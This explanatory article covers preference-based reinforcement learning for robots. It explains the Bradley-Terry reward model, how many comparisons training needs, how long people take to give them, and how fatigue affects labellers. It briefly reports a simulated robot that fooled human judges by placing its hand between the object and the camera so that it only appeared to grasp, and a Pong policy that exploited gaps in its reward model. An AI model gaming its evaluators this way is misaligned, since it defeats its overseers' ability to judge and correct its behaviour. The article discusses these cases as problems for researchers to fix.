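# Collecting preference feedback from real people in robot training

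## What does a robot ask a person, and how does the answer train it?

In preference-based reinforcement learning, people compare examples of how a robot or other machine behaves, and an algorithm learns from their answers what to reward. A typical question shows two short video clips of a robot moving and asks which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two groups who proposed it independently in 2011. Later work usually starts from the version in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which was used to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. Chatbot developers later adopted a closely related method called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

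The method takes up people's time. In *Learning through human feedback*, an account of the same work for general readers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write that people must compare several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, and that this number would have to fall before the method suited real-world problems.

### Why not write the reward down?

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each step, the robot observes its situation through a camera or the angles of its joints, takes an action, and then receives a number called the reward. The robot's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it observes, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. Only the reward defines the task. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but for a robot in a kitchen, somebody has to write a formula to calculate it.

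Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot that should clean a table. The reward formula has to work from the robot's sensors, and no sensor measures "clean", so a designer picks something measurable that usually goes along with cleanliness. In the table-cleaning task of the *VLMgineer* (2025) benchmark, coloured cubes stand for dust, and a score from 0 to 1 measures how far, on average, the robot has pushed them toward a target circle. That is enough for a benchmark, but on a real table the same formula would give a full score for pushing the crumbs into the circle and the cups onto the floor, and zero for wiping up milk.

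The designer can add terms for intact cups and dry surfaces, but each term needs a weight, and raising one weight makes the other terms count for less. In practice, people set the weights by trial and error. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that eight teams that had trained driving software all said they had tuned their rewards this way.

Software can now write rewards too. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) asked for a simulated humanoid that would walk up to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. Eureka, an earlier program in which a language model writes and revises the reward code, produced a humanoid that threw the package. Their system adds a model that analyzes videos of the result, and its humanoid pushed the package. This is progress, but another AI model scored how well the instruction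 was followed, and a person still had to put the whole intention into words beforehand.

People often can't write a reward formula for a movement but can still tell good from bad when they see it. The standard example is a backflip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that its researchers spent two hours writing a reward for a backflip, and the result was clumsier than the one they got by comparing clips for less than an hour. Demonstrating the movement also avoids the need for a formula, but few people can demonstrate a backflip for a one-legged robot.

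### The loop

Reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for a person to score. Christiano and colleagues therefore train the policy with a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour so as to predict the person's answers. The reward model scores all of the robot's behaviour, while the person judges only a small sample of it.

Hopper, for example, is a simulated one-legged robot that is supposed to travel to the right. Its policy starts out random, so at first the robot mostly falls over. The program records these attempts and cuts them into segments, which last 1.5 seconds in the robot tasks. It picks pairs of segments to show a person, favouring pairs for which several copies of the reward model make different predictions.

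Each pair becomes a query. The person watches the two clips side by side and picks one of four answers: left is better, right is better, tie, or can't tell. Christiano and colleagues gave their paid labellers a short guide for each robot. For Hopper, labellers were to compare first how far the middle of the robot moved to the right and, if the clips were about equal on that, how high the middle was. They were to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. The program stores the answer, called the label, with the two segments.

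Next the program refits the reward model, a small neural network, to the labels collected so far. The network takes what the robot observed and did at one step and outputs a number. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the policy on those numbers, as it would on a hand-written reward. Hopper gets a little better at staying up. Its new movements supply new clips, and the cycle repeats.

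The robot keeps practising with the current reward model while the person compares a pair and the system refits the model.

The questions need to be spread across training rather than all asked at the start. Christiano and colleagues tested asking them all at the start with a simulated teacher (a program that answers from a known reward function), and the results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In the game of Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Leike and colleagues explain that as the policy changes, it reaches situations for which the reward model has no labels. Some of the model's reward predictions there are too high, and training pushes the policy toward those situations. In Hopper's case, a reward model fitted only to clips of falling has no basis for telling a good hop from a strange one. A human teacher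 would not fix this, because the problem is what the clips contain.

The person has to be available for much of the run, but not constantly. In the robot experiments, a quarter of the comparisons came from the random policy at the start. The rate of questions then fell to half its initial level after 2 million time steps and to a quarter after 6 million. Kaufmann and colleagues include in their definition of the field that the person need not be present continuously. But the schedule matters, and the paid labellers signed up for time slots. When one departed from the usual labelling pattern on Hopper, the robot's progress became irregular.

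Answering questions while a robot trains is awkward for someone who has the robot at home. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, object that it keeps users in the training loop and may expose them, or the hardware, to unsafe movements while the policy is still poor. They prefer to collect labels on a fixed set of recordings and train afterwards. A similar arrangement failed in 2017, but their recordings mix random, middling and expert behaviour in a 1:2:2 ratio, so the labels cover good movement from the start. Making such recordings requires a robot that already performs well at least some of the time. Without one, people have to judge the robot's new behaviour as it learns.

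### From an answer to a number

To fit a reward model to answers like "left is better", the algorithm needs a link between rewards and choices. Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every competitor a positive strength and sets the chance that one beats another at its share of their combined strength. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the step from there to rewards: write each strength as the exponential of a score, which may then be any number at all. For two clips A and B,

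$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Here $R_A$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over the steps of clip A, and $P(A \succ B)$ is the predicted chance that the person prefers A. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model's predictions sum to 2.0 for clip A and 1.0 for clip B. The gap is 1, and the formula gives A a 73% chance. The person then answers, and the algorithm measures how badly the prediction did with the cross-entropy loss:

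$$\text{loss} = -\left[\,\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\,\right]$$

The two weights $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ record the answer. If the person chose A, then $\mu_A$ is 1 and $\mu_B$ is 0, and the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31. Refitting changes the network to reduce the total loss over the stored labels. An unexpected answer has a stronger effect on this than an expected one, because the gradient of the loss with respect to the difference between the two sums has size 0.73 if the person chooses B and 0.27 if the person chooses A.

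The formula depends only on the gap between the two sums, so sums of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%. Comparisons can therefore reveal differences in reward but no absolute level, as a statistical review also called *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues rescale the predicted rewards to a standard average and spread before training the policy on them. A label also covers a whole clip, 15 to 60 steps in the robot tasks, and the person doesn't mark which step made the difference. The reward model can separate the good moments from the rest only by fitting many labels at once.

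People sometimes press the wrong key even on the easiest pair, but the plain formula gives an error almost no probability when the gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that the person answers at random 10% of the time. This barely changes the prediction in the example, which drops from 73% to 71% (0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.50). The effect is much larger with a gap of 10, where a wrong answer produces a loss of 10 under the plain formula but only 3 under the adjusted one, so a single mistake distorts the reward model much less. The 10% is an assumption, not a measured error rate for these labellers.

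It also covers only random mistakes, and people can make the same mistake consistently. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead held its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This consistently fooled the people judging the clips, so the reward model learned to reward the trick. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the judges could see depth.

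The algorithm treats the answers "tie" and "can't tell" differently. A tie sets both weights to one half, so the loss is lowest when the two sums are equal. In the example above, a tie gives a loss of 0.81, and refitting the reward model moves the sums of 2.0 and 1.0 closer together. *RENEW* (2026) still uses this formula and labels two equally good segments 0.5. If the person answers "can't tell", the program drops the pair and the reward model learns nothing from it. The person has still watched both clips, so a query budget, the total number of questions a training run may ask people, should include skipped questions.

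In their guide for a simple task, balancing a pendulum, Christiano and colleagues told labellers to expect many ties, where the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many cases of "can't tell", where it had swung off the edge of the screen.

### Who is answering?

The mathematics is the same whoever answers, but the answers may differ. A non-expert user has no training in robotics or machine learning and did not design the task, but would have the robot at home and wants it to do something in particular. A paid labeller may know just as little about robots, but applies someone else's standard from a written guide. A researcher who labels knows the task, usually knows how the algorithm will use the answer, and wants the experiment to work.

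Christiano and colleagues describe their feedback as coming from non-experts. For most of their benchmark tasks, it came from contractors who knew neither the simulated robots nor the algorithm. For two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the answers because time was short. The researchers also supplied all the labels for the new behaviours, including the backflip. The backflip is the method's best-known result, but it shows what the method's inventors could teach a simulated robot and is only weak evidence of what non-experts could. The contractors' results are not strong evidence either, because each comes from a single training run.

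In *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues expect it to matter whether crowd workers or researchers give the feedback, since crowd workers label mainly for money while researchers have their own reasons to take care. They cite a language experiment in which paid workers agreed with the researchers on 38% of items in one task and 46% in another. The researchers agreed among themselves on only 60% of a small subset, so some of the disagreement came from the questions rather than the workers. Many of the papers they surveyed do not say who gave the feedback.

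According to *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), most robotics research on learning from human preferences takes its answers from a known reward function, because asking people costs too much. It uses actual human preferences only for a few demonstrations, such as teaching a robot to lift its left leg.

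## How many answers does training need, and how long do they take to give?

The main cost of asking people is their time. If a training run puts $N$ queries to a person, the human time $T$ is

$$T = N\,(t_{\text{clips}} + t_{\text{watch}} + t_{\text{decide}}) + T_{\text{wait}}$$

Here $t_{\text{clips}}$ is how long the person waits for the system to produce the next pair of clips, $t_{\text{watch}}$ is how long the clips take to watch, and $t_{\text{decide}}$ is how long the person takes to choose an answer and press a key. $T_{\text{wait}}$ is the time when the person has nothing to answer because the robot is training. Skipped queries count toward $N$.

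Christiano and colleagues kept the times for watching, deciding and waiting short. Their robot clips lasted 1.5 seconds, and contractors answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds. If they watched both clips at once and only once, they spent the other 1.5 to 3.5 seconds deciding. They seldom had to wait, because the robot kept practising while they answered. When the server ran out of queries, the instructions were to wait a minute and refresh the page.

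At that pace, the 700 queries for one simulated robot take 35 to 58 minutes. The Atari games took 5,500 queries each. Across all the experiments with people, answering the queries took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. For the backflip, the researchers answered 900 queries themselves in under an hour, or less than 4 seconds per query. They needed 800 queries to teach Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg.

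### How human answers compared with synthetic ones

Christiano and colleagues also trained each robot on 350, 700 or 1,400 answers from a simulated teacher that made no mistakes. With 700 answers, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

Human answers were usually slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, so 700 human answers were as useful as 350 to 700 synthetic ones. The exception was Ant, a four-legged robot, which learned much better from human answers. The researchers had asked labellers to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and they think this instruction made the task easier to learn. If so, the result reflects the labelling guide more than a general advantage of human feedback.

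On the Atari games, training with human answers often worked about as well as training with 40% fewer synthetic ones. The researchers suggest this may be because labellers made mistakes, disagreed about the same run, and worked at uneven rates, so that too many labels covered the same stretch of training. In Qbert, the program never got past the first level with human feedback, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. These ratios are rough because each task had only one run with human feedback. Still, anyone replacing a simulated teacher with people should allow for up to twice as many queries.

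The researchers also estimated that 5,000 labels took about 5 hours of work, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for a day of computing. Since the two costs were already similar, they saw little to gain from reducing the number of answers much further. That reasoning works for an employer who can hire someone else when the first labeller has had enough, but not for a person who wants their robot to learn their own preferences, because nobody else can answer for them.

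### Why long clips and physical robots cost more

A clip can be too short to save time. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that with very short clips, labellers needed a while just to understand the situation. With longer clips, the time to judge grew roughly in proportion to the length, and they tried to choose the shortest clips for which this held. Longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Some earlier experiments had asked people to compare whole attempts at a task. The 2017 experiments collected about a hundred times as many answers as those did, in less than ten times the human time.

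Some tasks take too long to show in a clip of a second or two. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained a physical Franka arm to fold shorts, put toast on a plate and set a table. They showed annotators videos of whole attempts because two short segments may come from different stages of the task, which makes them hard to compare. If each attempt lasts a minute and both videos play side by side, 700 queries take almost 12 hours just to watch.

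A physical robot also produces clips slowly. A simulator can run many copies of a robot faster than real time, but a real arm takes a full second to produce a second of behaviour, and someone may then have to put the objects back. In the 2017 robot experiments, labellers saw 700 pairs of clips, or 35 minutes of footage, which was less than 1% of what the robot did. A physical robot would have needed at least 58 hours to produce all of that behaviour.

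Newer methods need much less practice than that. In *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), training a physical arm took an average of 63 minutes over five tasks, compared with 81 minutes for an earlier method. People in those experiments corrected the arm by taking control of it, not by comparing clips, but the figure gives an idea of how long someone comparing clips might wait. A person who answers 100 queries at 4 seconds each during a 63-minute run spends less than 7 minutes answering. If they have to stay nearby, the run also takes up the other 56 minutes of their time.

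In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) had one user train four policies in parallel, so the user could answer queries for one policy while waiting for the others. The user was an expert who knew the method and the tasks. Each policy had a budget of 36 to 100 queries, depending on the task, and the sessions lasted from about 22 minutes to an hour. If every policy used its full budget, the average was 9 to 11 seconds per query, including waiting. A user with one robot and one task would have had no other policies to attend to while waiting.

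Even in simulation, producing clips can take longer than judging them. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) taught a simulated car to drive around a track. They tested an older method called ReQueST, in which the computer designs each clip to be as informative as possible. Each 50-step clip took 3 minutes and 14 seconds to produce. ReQueST needed 75 clips to reach its best result, so the person spent about 242 minutes waiting and 102 minutes labelling.

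Their own method has the person drive the car in a learned simulator for ten rounds of about 30 seconds each, then cuts the clips from those drives. Producing the clips this way takes five minutes instead of four hours, but it requires existing recordings to build the simulator. The researchers made 600 recordings by playing the game themselves, which would take another five hours at half a minute per round.

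### Budgets for simulated teachers

A simulated teacher answers instantly and for free, so researchers who use one can make far more queries. Hejna and Sadigh cite 25,000 queries for learning to open a drawer with PEBBLE, a 2021 method that lets the robot explore before the first query and reuses the robot's past experience. They also say some tasks have required up to 50,000.

The appendix of *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) lists maximum budgets of 25,000 and 50,000 queries for two simulated tasks, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. For four other tasks, such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, the budgets were 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000. The researchers chose these limits in advance, so the figures show that the robot could learn with that many answers, not that it needed them all.

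The same researchers taught simulated robots to walk and run with only 400 to 1,400 queries. Handling objects takes more queries, partly because many of these tasks have stages. Hejna and Sadigh point out that a teacher can't say where a block should go until the robot has learned to grasp it. Lee and colleagues also changed the starting positions and goals between attempts, and their clips for these tasks were only 10 steps long.

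At 4 seconds per query, 25,000 queries take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. The table also gives the time at 44 seconds per query, the pace in a Pittsburgh study that the next section describes.

| Queries | At 4 seconds each | At 44 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 minutes | 73 minutes |
| 700 | 47 minutes | 9 hours |
| 1,250 | 83 minutes | 15 hours |
| 25,000 | 28 hours | 306 hours |
| 50,000 | 56 hours | 611 hours |

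Hejna and Sadigh report cutting the number of queries by a factor of 20 by first training the reward model on other tasks, which would reduce 25,000 queries to 1,250. Answering those would take one long sitting at the faster pace or two working days at the slower one. For the drawer they actually used 1,000 queries, which would take 67 minutes or 12 hours. These answers also came from a simulated teacher. If human answers were only half as efficient, as in the worst of the 2017 robot tasks, the times would double.

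### Why the number of queries is a poor measure

Two methods can use very different numbers of queries and still take about the same amount of human time. Kazantzidis and colleagues compared two kinds of feedback on clips from their driving simulator. Marking a step of a clip as good, unsafe or neutral took 1.66 seconds, and comparing two clips took 7.09 seconds. The best result with marks needed 2,205 answers, which took 61 minutes, while the best with comparisons needed 500 answers, which took 59 minutes. The researchers therefore plot the two methods against minutes of feedback rather than the number of queries. Comparisons were the better choice because the car drove better for about the same amount of human time. One main labeller gave the answers, so the timings may not hold for other people.

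Comparisons took 7.09 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 6.47 seconds, so some pairs must have taken far longer than others. It is easy to choose between a car that stays on the road and one that spins off, but hard to tell apart two cars that take the same bend at slightly different speeds.

Trying to reduce the number of queries can make them harder to answer. If a method halves the number of queries but each one takes twice as long, the person saves no time. When Hejna and Sadigh chose the pairs with the most disagreement between copies of the reward model, the two clips often looked identical to a person, so they let their user skip such pairs and picked more of the pairs at random. *SENIOR* (2025) instead favours pairs in which the robot moves in clearly different ways, so that people can compare them easily.

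The length of the clips matters too. Hejna and Sadigh used clips of 25 steps where Lee and colleagues had used 10, and found that the longer clips improved PEBBLE as well. On the sweeping task, the budget fell from 50,000 queries to 2,500, a factor of 20, but the total number of steps in the clips fell only by a factor of 8 because each clip was longer. The viewing time saved depends on how fast the clips play.

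One viewing can also produce several labels. Torne and colleagues asked for a separate preference on each criterion the annotator cared about, such as speed or hygiene. For the toast task, 295 pairs of videos produced over 1,477 labels, about five per pair. Collecting each label was roughly 50% faster than asking for one overall preference, because the annotator watched the videos only once for all five. If that means half the time per label, each pair still took about two and a half times as long as a single overall preference would have. The same work can be reported as 1,477 labels or 295 queries, and neither count shows how many hours it took.

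### What researchers ask of people now

Recent experiments with people use far fewer queries than those with simulated teachers. In *CLARIFY* (2025), the researchers labelled 1.5-second clips themselves and gave 20 answers per run in one experiment and 100 in another. The 2026 driving experiments used up to 500 comparisons per method, and the toast task used 295 pairs of full-length videos.

Training with few queries has some precedent. In 2021, Lee and colleagues taught a simulated Hopper to do a backflip with 50 queries, compared with 900 in 2017, and used 200 to make a four-legged robot wave a front leg. They answered the queries themselves and needed at most an hour for any one behaviour. Each behaviour was a demonstration with no score to compare across papers, so the drop from 900 to 50 doesn't establish an eighteenfold saving. It also doesn't show that 50 answers from someone else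 would be enough.

Some studies use volunteers. For *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five people labelled queries after reading a task description and doing a short practice round. The screen also showed each clip's total reward to help them decide when a pair was unclear. This probably made deciding quicker, but it requires an existing reward formula, which a user teaching a robot something new wouldn't have.

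The formula at the start of this section leaves out the time taken by the practice round. Christiano and colleagues told their Atari labellers to play each game for five minutes before judging any clips. Five minutes is negligible compared with the time needed to answer 5,500 queries, but it would be almost four times as long as answering 20 queries at 4 seconds each.

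## What does a long feedback session do to the person?

The times in the last section hold only if a person answers the 700th query as quickly and carefully as the first. Christiano and colleagues' reward model allows for a 10% chance of a random answer, and that chance stays the same throughout the session. But people get tired, bored or fed up, which can change their answers in different ways.

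### How tiredness and boredom could change the answers

Concentrating for a long time causes mental fatigue, and a tired person may guess more often or settle for a quick answer that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. In their 2023 review of feedback from real people, Kaufmann and colleagues also mention straightlining, or picking the same option again and again whatever the question. Guesses add noise, so the reward model needs more labels to learn the same thing. Repeatedly pressing the same key can do more harm. If the program always puts the robot's newer clip on the right, a person who keeps choosing left trains the reward model to score the older behaviour higher. Putting the clips on random sides prevents this bias, although the repeated answers still add noise.

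Physical fatigue comes from the movements needed to answer. Pressing a key 700 times takes little effort for most people but may take a lot for someone with limited use of their hands. They may have to stop while they can still concentrate, so the main effect is fewer answers.

People can get bored even when the work is easy, because the clips show the same robot doing the same task. A bored person may miss a brief collision and judge by whatever is most obvious, such as speed. The reward model would then learn a lot about speed and little about collisions.

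Someone who loses motivation may rush or leave. *DQN-TAMER* (2018) points out that people may not stay until a robot has finished learning, and reports that earlier algorithms learned less well once the feedback stopped. If the feedback stopped, a reward model would still have its existing labels but would get none for the robot's newer behaviour.

Collecting more labels may not fix all of this. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, a paper on chatbot training, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue that if strain pushes many people's answers in the same direction, averaging won't remove the bias. They propose this as a hypothesis and have no measurements yet.

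### Half an hour of comparisons in Pittsburgh

The clearest evidence on workload comes from people with paralysis. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) recruited ten adults, with an average age of 45, who had limited use of their arms because of a condition such as a stroke or spinal cord injury. They averaged 48 out of 91 on a standard scale of how independently people can move and look after themselves, but scored close to the maximum for communication and thinking.

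Participants watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things in a kitchen. They gave their preferences for how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. Each person did this in three ways, in an order that varied from person to person.

In one method, people filled in a questionnaire, choosing a level for each setting in seven parts of the task. This took 4 minutes and 10 seconds on average. In another, they watched the task in stages and commented freely, by speech or in writing, which took 6 minutes and 16 seconds on average. Their comments ranged from 4 to 226 words, and a language model turned them into rules for the robot.

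The remaining method was to compare pairs of robot settings. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. By then participants had completed 41 ± 2 comparisons on average, or one every 44 seconds. At that pace, all 153 would have taken almost two hours. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so doubling the options from 18 to 36 would raise the number of pairs from 153 to 630.

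Participants rated the workload of each method on the NASA-TLX, a standard survey of a task's mental, physical and other demands. They found comparisons more demanding than free comments on every scale. Free comments also took less mental and physical effort than feedback by questionnaire, but scored slightly worse on overall effort and frustration. That difference reversed without one participant, who was still exhausted from doing the comparisons immediately beforehand. The abstract calls the reduction in workload significant, but the paper reports no statistical test of it.

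The exhausted participant's experience suggests that fatigue from comparisons can carry over into the next task, though this is only one person. The averages are harder to interpret because the comparisons lasted almost five times as long as the free comments, about half an hour versus six minutes, and might have felt more demanding just because they took longer.

Preference-based reinforcement learning also doesn't normally require people to compare every pair. Researchers can use active query selection, which means choosing the queries whose answers should improve the reward model most, and participants might have finished a smaller set within the half hour. Shankar and colleagues argue that even with active query selection, the task would be too demanding for people with paralysis, but they did not test this.

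The researchers set the time limit, so 41 is not the number at which people gave up. The count hardly varied, even though some participants could move much more easily than others, which suggests that the pace depended more on the length of the videos than on the effort of answering. All ten could speak or type, most were comfortable with technology, and they watched the robot on a screen rather than sharing a room with it. The researchers cite earlier work in which people gave similar opinions on screen and in person, as long as the task was simple.

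The study's biggest gap is that it measured how hard the work felt but not whether the answers got worse. Someone can find a session exhausting and still answer the last query as well as the first. The researchers also could not compare the resulting robot behaviour, because nobody finished the comparisons.

With shorter clips, people can answer far more in half an hour. In *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 20 non-expert users judged simulated robots such as Hopper and Cheetah. They made 8.7 comparisons per minute, or about 261 in 30 minutes, and rated single clips at 14 per minute. For Cheetah, a comparison took at least twice as long as a rating, mainly because the two clips looked so similar. In self-reports, participants also described comparisons as more demanding and said they felt more insecure and discouraged when making them.

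### Do the answers get worse?

In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to measure fatigue bias in reinforcement learning. No later study appears to have plotted the accuracy of robot preferences against the number of queries answered. The closest is an experiment with the labelling program FARPLS, which timed people's answers and repeated some queries.

In *FARPLS*, Lyu, Das and colleagues (2024) first asked 12 people to compare 36 pairs of clips of a simulated arm putting a can in a bin. The participants were 19 to 28 years old, and most knew little about robots. They took only 15 minutes on average, yet three became bored and mentally exhausted, and one called the work "incredibly tedious". Many kept asking how many pairs were left. The paper says that fatigue lowers the quality of labels, but this part of the study relied on interviews and did not measure this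 effect.

The interviews also showed that answers can change because a person learns something about the robot, independently of fatigue. One participant thought at first that the robot must not knock the can over, because it probably couldn't pick it up afterwards. Then he saw it knock the can over and pick it up, and collisions became less important to him. His early and late labels therefore followed different standards.

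FARPLS is meant to help with these problems. It shows two videos side by side, with buttons that jump to moments such as a collision or the release of the can. Charts highlight unusual features of a clip, such as a very long path. The program starts with pairs that cover a wide range of behaviour, so that people can work out what matters to them. It repeats an earlier pair after the first 15 new ones, and then after every ten. If the person's answers match, it praises them; if not, it suggests a break.

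To evaluate FARPLS, the researchers recruited 42 other people. Half used FARPLS and half used a plain interface with the two videos and a progress bar. Each person answered 115 queries, ten of which were repeats.

| Average per person | Plain interface | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to a repeated pair | 79% | 89% |
| Labelling time | 22.5 minutes | 31.3 minutes |
| Boredom, from 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.19 |
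| Mental effort, from 1 to 7 | 3.28 | 3.00 |

The differences in consistency, time and boredom were statistically significant, but the difference in mental effort was not. FARPLS users gave more consistent answers but took 39% longer, so they may not have used their time better. If every answer has the same chance of being a random guess between the two clips, and people who aren't guessing always pick the same clip of a pair, then two answers to the same pair always match when neither is a guess and match half the time otherwise. The plain interface's 79% consistency would then mean that about 24% of answers were guesses, and FARPLS's 89% would mean about 12%. Averaging out the extra guesses would take roughly a third more labels, which people using the plain interface could have supplied in the time they saved. On this rough estimate, the two interfaces are about equally efficient.

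However, more labels would not make up for details that people never notice. Of the 21 people using the plain interface, 14 overlooked how hard the robot pressed on things, and 8 overlooked the angle at which it held the can. FARPLS users saw these details, although they tended to give some of them low priority. Lyu and colleagues did not train a reward model on the answers, so it is unclear whether the extra detail would make a better robot. They also tested all the features together, so any of them could have produced the improvement.

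In both groups, people took less time per pair as the session went on. The researchers interpret this as learning, but rushing would have produced the same pattern. Consistency on the repeated pairs could help distinguish the two, since it should fall if people are rushing, but the paper reports only the average over the whole session. Each half of the session contained about five repeats per person, or about 210 across all 42 people, which would be enough to reveal a large decline.

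### What surveys and text labelling suggest

Survey researchers have studied the same problem for longer. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* (Bansak and colleagues, 2018) asked people to make up to 30 choices between options that differed in several features. Bansak and colleagues found a small but detectable increase in satisficing, which means answering with less care, and concluded that researchers can ask for dozens of such choices without much loss of quality. But Kaufmann and colleagues cite one study in which people's response behaviour changed severely later in the process, and another in which tired people gave answers that would spare them further work.

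The reassuring result may not carry over to robots. Thirty choices are few compared with 700. Someone reading a description can reread it, but someone whose attention lapses during a video may miss the only difference between two clips. A survey also combines answers from many people, so a few careless ones do little harm, while a robot at home may learn from a single person. But that person has to live with the result, so they have more reason to be careful than a paid respondent.

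The evidence from text labelling is less reassuring but also weaker. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. Two of them also produced more runs of five or more from the fifth batch on, when agreement among the annotators fell most steeply. They may have stopped thinking about each text, but batches with more texts of the same sentiment would also produce longer runs.

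*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour when people chose between two texts, and by 0.03 per hour when they used the richer answer format it proposes. Each group had only five people.

Older experiments had people praise or criticize a learning program as it acted, instead of comparing clips. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, describes earlier findings that people give a lot of feedback at the start and very little later. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the feedback also becomes less positive. Fatigue may be the cause, but *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) offers another possible explanation. Online workers trained a virtual dog that behaved badly, passably or well in its first two attempts, and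 they gave more positive feedback on its final attempt if it had behaved badly before. People therefore judge progress as well as performance, and may give less praise because the learner has stopped improving. This should affect comparisons less, since the person judges each clip against another one.

Some researchers assume a fatigue curve instead of measuring one. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates experts who tire as they classify images. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 5% of the workload and then declines toward 70%, with half of the drop complete after 37.5% of the workload. The curve's general shape comes from psychology, but the researchers chose the numbers for their simulation, so the numbers don't measure how quickly a person comparing robot clips would tire.

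### Which remedies help?

A time limit is the simplest precaution. The Pittsburgh study stopped comparisons at 30 minutes, and researchers who tune exoskeletons (wearable robots that assist movement) limit their sessions too. The user study in *CRED* (2026) asked only six queries per task and limited the number of methods each person tried, to avoid tiring them. These limits are sensible, but researchers set them in advance, so they don't show how long people can keep answering well. At 4 seconds per query, a person can answer 450 queries in 30 minutes, so a budget of 700 would need two sessions. The robot's training might have to pause between them.

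Stopping early also limits what the system learns. In *Explainable Active Learning for Preference Elicitation* (2023), the system learned the tastes of people who labelled 30 recipes better than those of people who labelled 15. The people who labelled 30 found it more exhausting, but much less than twice as exhausting.

Offering breaks makes sense, but neither the Pittsburgh study nor FARPLS compared sessions with and without them. FARPLS suggested a break after an inconsistent answer, but the effect of that suggestion can't be separated from the effects of the charts and the order of the pairs. It would also be hard to answer the question from existing chatbot data, which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note usually lacks records of breaks and time on task. Researchers running robot studies could record both with very little effort.

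People should also be able to set their own pace. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), participants labelled a game one step at a time. Of those who had 1.5 seconds per step, 64% expected to be less accurate with only 1 second, and 69% expected a greater mental burden. These figures are participants' predictions, not measurements.

Showing queries in random order stops fatigue from always affecting the same ones. This is easy with a fixed set of recordings, but only partly possible when the robot learns during the session, because clips of its newest behaviour don't exist at the start. The person is then most tired when judging the robot's best movements, and those pairs may also be the hardest to tell apart. Repeating a few early pairs near the end would help separate the effect of fatigue from that of harder pairs, because the clips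 would be the same.

The evidence for practice rounds is stronger, but still indirect. People in the FARPLS experiments became faster with experience, and at least one changed his mind about what mattered. Discarding the first few answers would keep some of these changes out of the training data. Kaufmann and colleagues report that initial guidelines generally improve label quality in other fields, but warn that the first examples people see can influence their later choices. Practice clips should therefore show a range of behaviour without suggesting which is best. Practice also adds to the time people spend beyond labelling, which can already be long. In the FARPLS evaluation, people labelled for only about 20 to 30 minutes, but the whole session took 90 to 120 minutes, including instructions, loading times and interviews.

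Higher pay seems to increase the amount of feedback more reliably than its quality. Kaufmann and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed. Several studies found that performance bonuses did not improve labels, and others found that higher wages led people to do more work but not better work. Making the task more interesting may help more. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reports that game-like elements have increased both the amount and the quality of feedback, though this finding is not specific to comparisons of robot clips. Several participants in the FARPLS evaluation said they would find the work more rewarding if they could see the robot improve, which they could not because their clips came from a fixed collection. A robot that trains between queries could show its progress, but the person would have to stay nearby while it learned.

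## How reliable are the answers of non-expert users?

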